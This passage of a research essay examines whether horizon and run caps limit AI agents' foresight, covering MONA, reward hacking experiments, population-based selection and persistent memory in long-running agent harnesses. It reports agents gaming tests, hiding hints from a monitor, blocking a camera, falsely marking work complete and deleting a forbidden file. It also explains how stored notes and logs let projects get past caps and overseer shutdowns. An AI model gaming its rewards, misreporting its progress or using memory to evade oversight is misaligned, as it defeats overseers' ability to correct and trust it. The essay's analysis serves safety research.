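Whether the horizon is counted in primitive steps or in choices matters just as much in training. If training credits each of the courier's choices with the rewards of only the next five primitive steps, a ten-step drive towards an empty stretch of corridor gets no credit. If it counts the rewards of the next five choices instead, the drive can get credit for a later delivery to the far desk. A limit on how far ahead training counts rewards does not affect options learned by imitation, as in the experiments of Kobayashi and colleagues, because imitation does not use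 rewards.

A limit on the length of a run can likewise count decisions or time. A model trained by Li, Yang and colleagues made about thirty moves in Sokoban within a limit of six decisions. A limit of five moves would stop the courier halfway through its first ten-cell drive.

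## Value estimates and approval: foresight supplied from outside the search

A planner that looks only a few steps ahead can still take the distant future into account if it has a good estimate of what will happen after those steps. A chess player does this when calculating four moves ahead and then judging the resulting position without calculating further. That judgement draws on years of earlier games, so it takes into account what tends to happen well after the fourth move.

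### A number at the edge of the search

Just as the model of an option splits the return at the moment the option stops, a planner can split it at the edge of its search. It considers sequences of n actions and scores each one by

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿV(sₙ)

The planner's world model predicts the first n rewards and the final state sₙ. The last term, V(sₙ), is a learned estimate of that state's value. Holtman's short-horizon planner has no such term, so nothing after its final step can affect its choice.

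At a discount factor of 0.9, the courier robot prefers the near desk however far it looks, so suppose the factor is 0.99. From the starting cell, the near desk then has a value of 0.970 and the far desk 6.690. A five-step search without a value estimate finds only the near desk. With an exact estimate, the fifth cell to the right has a value of 0.99³⁵ × 10 ≈ 7.034. A plan that ends there scores 0.99⁵ × 7.034 ≈ 6.690, which is the full discounted value of the far desk, even though that desk is thirty-five cells past the edge of the search.

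| The courier's search | Best plan that starts right | Best plan that starts left | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five steps, no estimate | 0 | 0.970 | Left |
| Five steps, exact estimate | 6.690 | 6.557 | Right |
| One step, no estimate | 0 | 0 | No preference |
| One step, exact estimate | 6.690 | 6.557 | Right |

(With an estimate, starting left scores nearly as well as starting right because the robot can turn round after one cell and lose only two steps.)

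When the estimate is exact, the robot only needs to look one step ahead. The value of each neighbouring cell already includes the best the robot can do from there, so it can compare its neighbours without working out a route to the far desk. Someone who inspected a log of its search would find one-step plans and value estimates, but not where the robot was going.

An estimate also reflects the discount factor used to learn it. Suppose an engineer tries to make the robot short-sighted by lowering the planner's discount factor to 0.9, but keeps an estimate that the robot learned at 0.99. The five-step plan to the right now scores 0.9⁵ × 7.034 ≈ 4.154, against 0.729 for the near desk, so the robot still turns right.

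A stored estimate can be out of date. If the far desk has closed since the robot learned its values, the robot drives thirty-five cells before its search reaches the desk and finds no reward there.

### When the estimate is imperfect

Learned estimates are rarely exact, so the length of the search still matters. Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024) tested how much it matters in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, using agents that must never enter an unsafe state, such as a robot that has to pass through the openings in two rotating walls without touching them. A neural network proposes each action. If a cautious backup policy could not bring the robot to safety after that action, a planner looks for a safe alternative, normally five steps ahead. It scores each plan by the rewards along the way plus the network's value estimate at the end.

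In one illustration, the planner can steer round an obstacle on either side, and the two routes look equally good within its horizon. A puddle that would reduce the agent's reward lies further along the right-hand route, beyond the planner's horizon. The network's value estimate is lower on that side, so the planner goes left.

Banerjee and colleagues compared horizons of 1, 5 and 9 steps in their hardest version of the rotating walls, where episodes could last up to 500 steps. The one-step planner did much worse than the five-step planner, earning less reward and needing the safety mechanism more often. The nine-step planner learned faster than the five-step one, but both eventually reached the same performance.

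The failure at one step is consistent with the courier's success, because the network starts out untrained and learns partly from the actions the planner chooses. The result for five and nine steps matters more for horizon caps. Once the network's estimate was good, four extra steps of search added nothing, so capping the horizon at five steps instead of nine would have slowed the agent's learning without changing its final performance.

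Banerjee and colleagues also proved that if the planner searches thoroughly and its estimate is never wrong by more than ε, its choice loses at most 2εγⁿ in long-run reward. Lengthening the search (n) from one step to nine lowers this bound by 57 per cent at a discount factor (γ) of 0.9, but by only 8 per cent at 0.99. So the further ahead an agent's objective reaches, the more the agent depends on its estimate and the less on the length of its search. The computation needed for search also grew roughly exponentially with the horizon in their tests. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to put an agent's foresight into the estimate, where a cap on search doesn't limit it.

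### How the future gets into the number

An agent can learn a long-range estimate without looking more than one step ahead. Each update in value iteration uses only the next reward and the next state's value, but that value also reflects the state after it. After forty passes, the value of the courier's starting cell reflects the reward at the far desk.

Limiting each update to looking one step ahead does not cap the training horizon at one step. To enforce that cap, a developer has to either start the values at zero and stop after a set number of passes, or leave the next state's value out of training altogether.

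### MONA: replacing later reward with approval

The best-developed proposal for a training cap is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (*MONA*; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), which replaces the learned value with a person's judgement. Google DeepMind's account of its safety approach singled out this version. Filan (2025), introducing an interview with David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, describes the approval as a human's sense of whether actions are generally good.

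MONA targets reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would reject if they understood it. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish single-step hacks from multi-step hacks, which require at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. Multi-step hacks are harder to catch, partly because an early step can undermine the evaluation of a later one.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise its return. A MONA agent instead learns to choose the action a that maximises

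rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

The first term is the immediate reward, and the second is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing what the action led to. In practice, the developers split each recorded episode into one-step episodes, add the approval to each step's reward and train as usual.

This is the one-step planner's formula with approval in place of the value estimate. The foresight now comes from the overseer's expectations about what will work, whereas a learned value reflects whatever led to reward during training, including strategies that nobody understood. The dispatcher who laid tokens along the corridor was supplying a kind of approval.

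Farquhar and colleagues prove that, in principle, this does not reduce performance. If the approval equals the exact future value of acting optimally after the current step, a one-step MONA agent is optimal for the whole task. If it equals the future value under some expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert. A less precise signal can also work if it ranks the right action highest. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a similar condition for language model agents. Maximising the total of the step scores preserves the best final outcome only if those totals rank the actions suitably. A score that depends only on the latest observation can fail because it leaves out earlier evidence that changes an action's value.

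Developers can also choose a horizon between one step and the whole episode. In the M-step version, the agent maximises

rᴵ₀ + γrᴵ₁ + … + γᴹrᴵ_M + (approval of the action that follows)

This rule cuts off rewards beyond the window instead of discounting them gradually, but those rewards can still influence the agent's current behaviour indirectly. They shape how the agent learns to act at later steps, and those later actions affect the reward it can get inside the current window. Farquhar and colleagues consider this indirect influence hard to predict but probably milder than the effect of optimising for the distant rewards directly.

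### What the agent has a reason to influence

The main theoretical result in *MONA* concerns control incentives. An agent has a control incentive over a variable if it could do better by controlling that variable directly. Farquhar and colleagues find these incentives by drawing a graph with an arrow from each variable to the variables it affects. A control incentive exists wherever a path runs from the agent's decision, through the variable, to a reward the agent is optimising.

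In ordinary reinforcement learning, such paths run through every later state to every later reward, so the agent has a control incentive over the rest of the episode. A MONA agent has a control incentive only over the state its action immediately produces, the immediate reward and the approval. Its action still affects later states and rewards, but they aren't part of the objective for that decision.

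A MONA agent is still trained to maximize approval, so it can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current step, but it gains nothing now from preparing to mislead the overseer later.

The theorem describes what training rewards, but a trained agent may do something else. For instance, if developers succeed in giving a model a character, it may pursue hacks that its training didn't encourage. An agent can also find the first half of a long hack by chance because that half is rewarded immediately, and the second half may then fall within its horizon. A longer horizon doesn't always bring more reward either. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small task in which a one-step agent receives a reward of 91 and a two-step agent receives −91. For these reasons, they don't claim that a short horizon is guaranteed to exclude any particular class of hack.

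### Tests that test nothing

In the first experiment, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, solved small Python problems in two steps. First it wrote ten test cases, which another model scored for validity and correctness but not for how well they covered the problem. Then the first model wrote the code and earned reward according to how many of its own tests the code passed, with a small penalty for length. Because the model was already good at such problems, the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

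Both training methods used the same rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning also credited the tests with the reward for the code that came after them, whereas MONA credited the tests only with their own score.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its code returned the input unchanged. It earned a high measured reward but did badly on separate, thorough tests. The MONA agent earned a lower measured reward but did better on the thorough tests, and for the sorting task it called Python's sorting function. These results held across ten runs of each method. Both agents tried multi-step hacks during training, so the difference came from what training reinforced.

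A second experiment had the model summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the application from the summary alone. The developers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70 per cent of the time. The ordinary agent learned to hint at nationality in ways that a monitor missed. The MONA agent did not learn to do this, and it scored about as well as an agent can without knowing the applicant's nationality.

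### The camera and the boxes

In the third experiment, Camera Dropbox, Farquhar and colleagues varied the optimisation horizon. The agent moves around a sixteen-cell grid and can push two boxes. It earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. The episode ends when a camera detects a box entering the hole, so the agent is meant to deliver only one. The hack is to block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole.

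The developers computed a policy that delivers a single box and used the value of each state under that policy as the approval. They added random noise to imitate a less perceptive overseer. The agent learned by value iteration with this approval added to its reward, at horizons from one step to the full fifty.

With accurate approval, the one-step agent delivered a single box, as intended. As the horizon grew, the agent blocked the camera from more starting positions. Noisy approval made short-horizon agents worse at the task, so the agent needed a longer horizon to do it well. Even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good performance with no hacking. With no approval, the agent also needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but it hacked less than with very noisy approval.

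In a variant with four boxes, the agent needed more boxes to block the camera, so developers could allow it a longer horizon before it learned to do so. Capping the horizon works as long as the cap is shorter than the shortest hack, but outside a toy environment nobody knows that length in advance.

Another test started with an agent that always blocked the camera. MONA training removed the habit in about as many steps as it took to teach the right behaviour from scratch. So MONA both keeps an agent from discovering the hack and stops rewarding a hack that the agent already knows.

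### When approval looks at results

This depends on the overseer judging actions by their predicted results, never their actual ones. Farquhar and colleagues place the ways of producing approval on a scale of safety. At the safest end, the overseer approves an action only if it would help the overseer finish the task itself. This is restrictive because the overseer needs to know how to complete the whole plan. Under a looser rule, the overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be the right choice in many cases. At the other end of the scale, the overseer waits until the episode ends and scores each action by the final reward, which recreates ordinary reinforcement learning.

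Multi-step reward hacking can return even with a one-step training horizon if the approval depends on the eventual outcome. In one design, a frozen copy of a model finishes the task after each of the agent's actions, and the result becomes the approval. The agent can't coordinate with its own future self, since the frozen model never learns. But when the developers tried this on the loan task, the agent learned to write summaries that swayed the frozen model's decision, and each summary earned credit for the outcome.

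Information about later outcomes enters here the same way it does in value learning. Each update covers only one step, but it uses an estimate of the reward expected over the rest of the episode.

### How long is a step?

The effect of a one-step limit depends on how a step is defined. *MONA* defines a step as ending when the agent receives a reward or a response from the environment that it could react to. Most tasks have a natural step, such as one turn in a conversation or one request to a website.

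By this definition, a macro-action of forty moves counts as one step because the courier carries it out without checking its surroundings, while an option that checks each cell on the way counts as forty. If a developer instead counts the option as one step because the planner chose it once, the one-step limit has no effect on a forty-cell journey.

In the test-writing experiment, MONA's effect depends on the model writing its tests and its code in separate turns. If the model had written them in a single turn, both rewards would have arrived together. A one-step agent would then have had the same incentive as the ordinary agent to write trivial tests, and MONA training would have been identical to ordinary training.

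Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise making steps no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately, and safely smaller than the agent would need to do something unacceptably dangerous in one step. They note that a larger step has much the same effect as a longer horizon. The second requirement gets stricter as agents improve, because a far more capable agent might do harm in a short step that a weak agent couldn't do in a long one. Nobody knows how short a step must be to prevent this.

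MONA also doesn't prevent single-step hacks, because they don't depend on a long horizon. In the coding task, the model could use the second step alone to write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. Flattery likewise takes only one reply. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) found that chatbots trained on single replies and those trained on whole conversations exploit automated scoring in some of the same ways, such as stacking several questions in one message.

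### Follow-up work

Few researchers appear to have built on MONA directly. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) repackaged the published code and reran the value-iteration version. For the version that trains a neural network, Heath used the original team's released data, in which the ordinary agent hacked in 91.5 per cent of cases. The MONA agent never hacked, and it did what its designers intended 99.9 per cent of the time. These figures confirm what the original team reported, but they are not an independent replication because they come from that team's data.

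Heath's new experiments replaced the perfect overseer with a learned one. One simple classifier predicted how likely an action was to belong to intended behaviour, another predicted how likely it was to belong to a hack, and the difference between the two predictions was the approval. The best agent trained this way never hacked, but it completed the intended task only 11.9 per cent of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with roughly a million in the original experiments, and most settings had only one run. As Heath acknowledges, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. So even for a sixteen-cell grid, it remains unknown whether a learned overseer can teach a MONA agent to be both competent and safe.

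*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives a reason for caution about the myopic half of MONA. It adapted a set of safety gridworlds for language model agents and found that training on the visible reward raised that reward while hidden safety performance stayed flat or fell. It concluded that standard changes to exploration and to how training assigns credit may not be enough to prevent this. MONA changes how training assigns credit, but it also adds a separate source of judgement, and it relies on that judgement to prevent the problem.

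Farquhar and colleagues developed MONA for agents whose strategies people can no longer follow. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, whose hacks developers could still detect and patch. Its drawback is that the agent won't learn a brilliant strategy that its overseer fails to recognise. Their example is move 37 by the program AlphaGo in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be excellent.

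### Ngo's case against myopic training

The ideas behind MONA and the objections to them both predate it. Farquhar and colleagues trace their approach to Paul Christiano's 2014 proposal for agents that act on approval, and to 2012 experiments by Knox and Stone that trained agents myopically on human feedback. They also cite Richard Ngo, who argued in 2020 that myopic training has no major benefit to justify its drawbacks.

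Ngo's central point is that training an agent short-sightedly doesn't make it think short-sightedly. Suppose the overseer knows exactly what people want. The best approval for an action is then its true long-run value. To earn that approval, the agent has to predict long-run values, which probably means reasoning about distant consequences. An agent trained in the ordinary way has to do the same. Ngo adds that any approval function A can be turned into an ordinary reward:

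r = A(s, a) − γ maxₐ′ A(s′, a′)

The subtracted term cancels the approval available at the next step, so an ordinary agent that maximises the long-run sum of r has the same best policy as a myopic agent that maximises A.

Defenders of myopic training accept both claims but argue that it limits the effects of human mistakes. Suppose someone mistakenly sets the reward at a broken desk to 1,000. An ordinary courier will head for that desk from anywhere in the corridor. If an overseer mistakenly approves one move in one cell, a myopically trained courier makes one bad move. Ngo replies that overseers' mistakes come in groups. An overseer who wrongly believes that the broken desk is valuable will approve every step towards it, so the courier will still end up there.

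That exchange is hard to settle in general because it depends on how the overseer decides what to approve. If people judge each step by forecasting its results, an error in the forecast spreads to every step that relies on it. If they can recognise a bad step in some other way, such as by noticing that the robot is about to force a locked door, the mistaken forecast does less damage. Defenders expect that people can do this, while Ngo doubts that it is enough for agents that must find new strategies.

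Ngo argues that tampering with rewards is difficult, so an agent is unlikely to do it unless it intends to, and that myopic training does little to stop such intentions from forming. Camera Dropbox provides some evidence against this. Its agent learned to block the camera from reward over many steps, and a shorter horizon removed the behaviour. But that agent had only the goals its training gave it, so the small grid can't test Ngo's worry about models that already have aims of their own.

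Ngo also argues that myopic agents can manipulate their overseers. If an overseer watches a series of actions before scoring them, and together those actions give a false impression of success, the overseer will approve them all. Defenders reply that the overseer should score each action before the series has gone far enough to create that impression. The loan experiment with the frozen model supports both sides, since the hack returned only when approval depended on results. Ngo considers even early scoring insufficient, because an overseer who predicts the agent's next moves can be misled by them.

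Myopic training makes the overseer's job harder. Suppose an agent sends an email and nobody can tell yet whether it was a good idea. In ordinary training, the overseer can wait for the reply and then reward the agent, and the training process credits the earlier decision to send the email. In myopic training, the overseer has to judge the email when the agent sends it. Defenders of myopic training answer that somebody has to predict consequences a century away in any case, and they would rather not leave that to the agent. They also expect overseers to have AI assistance that makes them more capable than the agent they oversee.

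### Selection from outside the training loop

Even if every update is short-sighted, something outside the updates may select for behavior that does better in the long run. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a minimal test in which an agent repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating earns half a point less than defecting now but adds a whole point at the next step. An agent that always cooperates therefore earns 0 per step, compared with −½ for one that always defects. The learner had a discount factor of zero, so it should have ignored the next step and defected, and with ordinary training it almost always did.

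The researchers then added population-based training, a common way to tune a learning process. It trains many copies of an agent side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. Large populations trained this way often learned to cooperate, even though the researchers had not changed the rewards or the discount factor. Some agents cooperated by chance and eventually earned more reward, so population-based training copied them.

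The same could happen to the courier. Suppose a firm trains twenty robots with a five-step cap, so that training favours the near desk, and every month it copies the robots that earned the most. A robot that happens to wander to the far desk earns 10, and its copies spread. The monthly selection therefore favours turning right because of the distant reward, even though training never credited the turn with that reward.

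Selecting over a longer period only partly explains the cooperation, because population-based training sometimes produced it even when agents were compared after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated a moment ago, so it receives the benefit of its previous choice, and the outer loop attributes that benefit to its current behaviour. A similar correlation affected Q-learning, a standard method, which had no outer loop and also used a discount factor of zero. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time.

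Their remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step, so the next learner to arrive gets any later benefit of its actions. This reduced cooperation nearly to its level under ordinary training, although some small populations still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. Context swapping did not work well in their simulation of a news recommender, where population-based training produced more accurate predictions but also changed users' interests faster and further. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60 per cent accurate, so a test on weak models could have missed it.

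Both environments were very simple, and the cooperation spanned steps within one continuing stream of experience, not separate episodes. But the mechanism requires only that a developer compare trained agents by their long-run results and keep the best. A developer who chose between model versions by how many customers stay for a year would be selecting in this way, whatever horizon cap applied during training.

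### How the caps fare

A planner with a value estimate can satisfy a clock cap or a decision cap and still pursue a reward far beyond it. To prevent this, a designer has to remove the estimate or build it only from rewards within the cap. If the designer uses a discount factor instead of a cap, the estimate needs the same low factor as the search.

An objective cap holds only if the value estimate takes the deadline into account. Suppose the courier has a shift of thirty steps but learned its values on endless shifts. It turns right towards a desk it can't reach in time, and earns nothing. If its estimate depends on how many steps remain, it turns left. Approval raises a different difficulty. The agent receives it within the episode, even when the overseer is considering effects that are years away. The agent's objective then stays inside the cap while its actions serve the overseer's longer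 plan.

MONA deliberately uses foresight supplied by people, outside the search, to get past a cap on the training horizon. The same cap can fail by accident when updates rely on learned values, when approval depends on results, when a step is too large, or when developers select among trained agents by their long-run performance. The number of steps written into the training code is the same in every case, so each has to be checked for separately.

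Capping the length of each run does the least to prevent the courier from reaching distant outcomes, because its value estimates are part of its software and survive a restart that wipes its working memory. A robot that looks only one step ahead and halts after every five moves still turns right at the start of each run, and it reaches the far desk on the eighth run.

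## Persistent memory: carrying a project across short runs

Information can survive a restart inside an agent's software, as value estimates, or outside the agent, in a file, database or notepad that one run writes and a later run reads. With this external, persistent memory, a project can continue for weeks even if each run lasts only minutes. Since 2025, developers have built AI agents that depend on it.

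### The store as part of the state

Suppose someone restarts a planner many times and wipes its working memory each time, but leaves it a store that it can read and write. Let xᵢ be the state of the world at the start of run i, and mᵢ the contents of the store. The run changes the world, may rewrite the store, and leaves a new pair behind:

(xᵢ, mᵢ) → (xᵢ₊₁, mᵢ₊₁)

Because the wipe removes everything else, the chance of each possible new pair of world and store depends only on the old pair, so the two together make up the state. The state must include the store because two runs that start in the same cell with different notes may drive in opposite directions.

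Short runs can therefore carry out a long policy. An agent that never stops keeps certain facts, such as where it is heading, in its working memory from one step to the next. A restarted agent can write those facts to the store at the end of one run and read them at the start of the next. If the store has room for them and the agent copies them correctly, it takes the same actions as the agent that never stops, without having to plan past the end of any run.

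Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling, in *Learning Policies with External Memory*, applied this idea to reinforcement learning by giving the agent a few bits of external memory that it reads as input and changes through its actions. In their example, a cart has to drive from an unloading point to a loading point and back, but can't sense whether it is loaded. Halfway along the track, the outward and return journeys look identical, so a fixed rule without memory sends the cart the same way every time and it never completes the round trip. With one bit of memory, the cart can set the bit at the unloading point, clear it at the loading point, and use it in between to choose which way to drive. With enough bits, the best policy that uses only the current input and the memory makes the agent behave optimally.

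### Eight runs and a notepad

Suppose the courier robot has a clock cap of five steps, a run cap of five moves and no value estimate. Without further instructions, it goes to the near desk, the only one in view. A dispatcher then attaches a notepad with the entry "right, 40 to go" and tells the robot to do the same two things on every run: drive in the direction on the pad, then write down the remaining distance. The robot earns 2 for each run in which it does both.

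In the first run, going left earns 1 at the third step and following the instructions earns 2 at the fifth, so the robot drives five cells to the right and changes the entry to "right, 35 to go". A discount factor of 0.9 doesn't change the choice, because the rewards are then worth 0.729 and about 1.18. In the second run, the robot has no memory of the first, but it reads the pad, drives another five cells and writes "right, 30 to go". In the eighth run, it reads "right, 5 to go" and delivers the parcel. This forty-step journey needs only seven bits of memory, enough for one direction and one number from 0 to 40.

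The delivery takes eight runs only if writing takes no time. If writing takes a step, each run has only four moves left and the delivery takes ten runs. Peshkin and colleagues describe both arrangements but usually prefer to make writing a separate action, because an agent with seven bits that writes and moves at the same time has 128 times as many actions to choose from.

None of the first seven runs needs to have the delivery as a goal. Each one drives right and updates the pad because its instructions require both and the reward arrives before the run ends. By Ward and colleagues' test, the dispatcher intends the delivery, but these runs don't.

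The pad can also record progress the robot hasn't made. Suppose a trolley blocks the robot throughout two runs, but the robot still subtracts five each time. On the eighth run, it writes "0 to go" while still ten cells short of the desk. The robot can't see that far on the ninth run, so the parcel stays there.

### Records, plans and goals

The dispatcher could have written several kinds of information on the pad, some giving more direction than others. Suppose the first run has ended at the fifth cell and the second is about to start.

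| What the pad holds | Example | What the second run can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| A record of what earlier runs did | "Moved right five cells" | Avoid repeating work, but find no reason to prefer either direction |
| A plan or subgoal | "Right, 35 to go" | Drive on without searching for a route |
| A statement of the goal | "Deliver to the far desk" | Continue only if it can work out the route itself |

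A planner that can look only a short way ahead gets its long-range direction from the stored plan. Like a value estimate, the plan holds the result of a search that the planner couldn't perform. A planner that can look far ahead but has to stop early needs only a statement of the goal, because each run can make a new plan from the current state. A record of progress shows which parts of the plan are finished, but doesn't give direction by itself. A capable agent may try to guess the rest of the plan from the record, sometimes wrongly.

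Most of today's language model agents are in the second position. Developers seldom limit how far ahead a model may think, but its context window limits how much text it can consider at once. When a long task fills the window, the agent has to drop part of its history or start again. The systems below are therefore good evidence about run caps but weaker evidence about caps on look-ahead.

### Anthropic's harness of November 2025

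A harness is the software that prompts a model, runs its tools and restarts it. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* described one for the company's Claude models. The post compares carrying a project across runs to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the shift before.

The usual remedy at the time was compaction, in which the harness replaces earlier parts of the conversation with a summary so that the same agent can carry on, in theory indefinitely. When Anthropic asked its Opus 4.5 model to build a copy of the Claude website, with compaction and repeated sessions but no further guidance, the result fell short of a usable product. Often the agent attempted everything at once and ran out of context halfway through a feature. In the next session, the agent had to guess what had happened and spent much of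 its time getting the basic application to work again. Later in a project, an agent starting a new session would see that much of the application already worked and declare the job finished.

Anthropic's solution starts with an initialising agent, which is the same model with a different prompt. It writes a script for starting the application, a progress file, and a first entry in git, a system that records every version of the code. It also expands the user's request into a list of features, each with steps for testing it. For the website, it listed more than 200 features, such as opening a new chat and getting a reply, and marked them all as failing.

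In each later session, the model reads the progress file and the git history to find out the state of the work. It implements one feature, leaves the code clean enough for another developer to continue, and writes an update. According to a talk write-up from the conference organiser AI Engineer (2026), the engineers kept the list in JSON, a strict data format, because their models were less likely to overwrite it.

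The feature list is both a plan and a record, since it describes what the finished product must do and which parts already work. It helps with premature stopping because a half-built application shows only what has been done, so an agent that started a session with just the application had no way to tell how much was missing.

However, the list is less useful when its marks are wrong. *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, ericfode's summary of the post, lists another failure in which agents marked features as complete without checking that they worked end to end. The courier made the same mistake when it subtracted five cells it hadn't driven. Anthropic gave the coding agent testing tools, and VentureBeat, a technology news site, reports that they made it better at finding bugs that weren't obvious from the code.

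Each session is prompted to leave a clean state and a written update for the next session, so doing this is part of its own task, just as updating the pad is part of the courier's.

### A compiler from two thousand sessions

A much larger project followed in early 2026, when sixteen agents running Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine code. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes the project in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. He used a script of a few lines to start a new session with the same prompt whenever one ended. In the prompt, he stated the problem and told the model to split it into small pieces, track its work, decide what to do next and continue until the result was perfect.

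Every session began in a fresh, isolated environment with its own copy of the shared code. To claim a task, the session wrote a small text file into a common folder, and if two agents claimed the same task, git forced one to choose another. The session then did the work, merged it with everyone else's changes, deleted its claim and ended. Carlini told the agents to keep detailed progress files, because each session started with no context and needed time to orient itself. Agents stuck on a bug often kept a list of approaches that had failed.

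The project took nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks and cost just under $20,000, or about ten dollars a session. The agents produced 100,000 lines of code without internet access. The compiler can build a working version of the Linux operating system for three processor families, and it passes 99 per cent of most compiler test suites. However, it relies on an existing compiler, GCC, for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and the programs it compiles run more slowly than those GCC compiles with all optimisations switched off. Towards the end, new features and fixes often broke old ones, and Carlini tried hard to fix several of the compiler's limitations but did not fully succeed.

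No agent was in charge, and Carlini set up no process for managing high-level goals. In each session, the agent usually picked whatever problem seemed most obvious next. The fixed prompt supplied the goal, and the tests supplied most of the subgoals, because any failing test was something to work on. A test suite is a useful plan here because rerunning it shows which parts are unfinished, regardless of what agents in earlier sessions wrote about their progress.

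This arrangement stopped working when the agents tried to compile Linux, which was one large test instead of hundreds of small ones. All sixteen hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's work. Carlini then wrote a new test that compiled most of Linux with GCC and only a random selection of files with the new compiler, so different agents found different bugs. Most of his effort went into tests and feedback of this kind. So the long-range direction still came partly from Carlini, who didn't direct each session but stepped in when the next small step was no longer clear.

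### Fewer restarts and fuller logs

As models improved in 2026, Anthropic removed some of these mechanisms. Its Sonnet 4.5 model had tended to wrap up work too early as it neared what it took to be the end of its context window, which engineers called "context anxiety". Compaction didn't fix this because the same agent continued with a shortened history. The problem was fixed by a context reset, which clears the window completely and starts a new agent with a structured handover of the current state and next steps.

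In a 2026 post on harness design, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.5 had largely lost the habit, so an engineer dropped the resets and ran each build as one continuous session with compaction. A separate planning agent expanded a request of one to four sentences into a specification, and the model still built from it one feature at a time. With Opus 4.6, the engineer dropped the one-feature rule as well. The model then worked coherently for more than two hours on a music production program, in a run that took about four hours and cost $124. The engineer kept the planning agent even though the plan no longer had to carry the project across restarts, because without it the model began building straight away and produced a less ambitious application.

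Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service, released in April 2026, that logs every event in a session and stores the log outside both the context window and the harness. The service keeps the full record because compaction involves irreversible decisions about what to keep, and it is hard to know in advance what an agent will need later. The model can reread any part of the log. If the harness crashes, a new one fetches the log and resumes from the last event.

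An overseer who enforces a run cap by killing the process causes the kind of interruption this design recovers from. The cap has an effect only if nobody restarts the harness or the overseer also controls the log.

### How memory fails as tasks lengthen

Persistent memory is less reliable than the example of the courier's pad suggests. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected more than 3,100 attempts by GPT-5 and Claude 4 models at tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They lengthened the tasks in stages, and performance held up at first, then dropped sharply at a different length in each domain.

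Two of the failures they found mainly in long tasks concern memory. In one, the agent no longer has the information it needs, as when an agent scrolling through a list of a project's contributors lost the counts it had read earlier. In the other, which they call catastrophic forgetting, the information is still in the context window but the agent stops acting on it. For example, an agent that had been told not to modify sensitive system files later wrote and ran a script that deleted one. This second failure is more worrying for safety, because the agent kept working on its task after it had stopped following the restriction.

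Wang and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures dominate long tasks. Their data support this better for planning than for memory, since memory limits, forgetting and false assumptions together made up only 27.5 per cent of failures. The models they tested are also a generation or more behind those of late 2026, so the task lengths at which they broke down are out of date.

Adding a larger store creates further problems. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, cites a test in which seven systems answered questions from memories that included outdated facts. On average, they got 27.9 per cent right. In other work the survey covers, reliability fell as irrelevant past sessions piled up, well before the store was full, and attackers planted hidden instructions in an agent's memory through ordinary conversation. Anyone who can write to the store can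 redirect later runs.

*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) provides the most direct measurement of what agents lose when they restart. Liu built 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules. An agent that knows nothing about a world fails within one life, Liu's term for an attempt, but an agent with a 300-character statement of the rules almost always succeeds. The layout changes from life to life, so remembering a route doesn't help. Liu compared one agent that played eight lives with its whole history in view to a chain of eight agents that played one life each and passed a note of up to 300 characters to the next.

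All six models did worse in the chain than as a single agent. After eight lives, the chain had reached the level the single agent reached after between 2.5 and 4.1. The chain's gains from experience were 19 to 48 per cent smaller than the single agent's, depending on the model. But on average the chain was still improving in its last life, so short notes slowed the learning without stopping it.

Liu then varied the handover to find the cause. When each new agent received the full record of earlier lives, it did about as well as the agent that had lived through them, so the restart itself did no harm. When the agents still played from 300-character notes but the writer of each note could consult the full record, the two strongest models recovered 70 and 82 per cent of the loss in the worlds where it was largest. Most of the loss therefore came from writing each note from the previous one instead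 of the full record. Some rules take several lives to notice, and an agent that has seen only one life and a short note lacks the evidence to find them. With the model gpt-6.1-sol, a correct fact survived from one note to the next 89 per cent of the time, but a missing fact appeared in the next note only 14 per cent of the time. Asking for better-organised notes made little difference.

By this account, the courier's pad is the easy case, because the dispatcher had already worked out the route. In worlds that gpt-6.1-sol could solve within two lives, the chain lost almost nothing, so short runs are better suited to following a settled plan than to discovering one. Liu advises developers to keep the raw record and write every summary from it, which Anthropic's session log makes possible. Developers who want better performance therefore have a reason to keep the raw record, even though an overseer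 might want to erase it.

### Wiping the notes

If notes carry a project across runs, an overseer might try to stop the project by deleting them. KC and Budathoki (2026) came close to testing this in *Handoff Debt*, a study of efficiency. They interrupted a coding agent at 181 points in 75 real software tasks and had a new agent take over the half-changed code. Some of the new agents also received the first agent's full log or notes based on it, and others received only the code.

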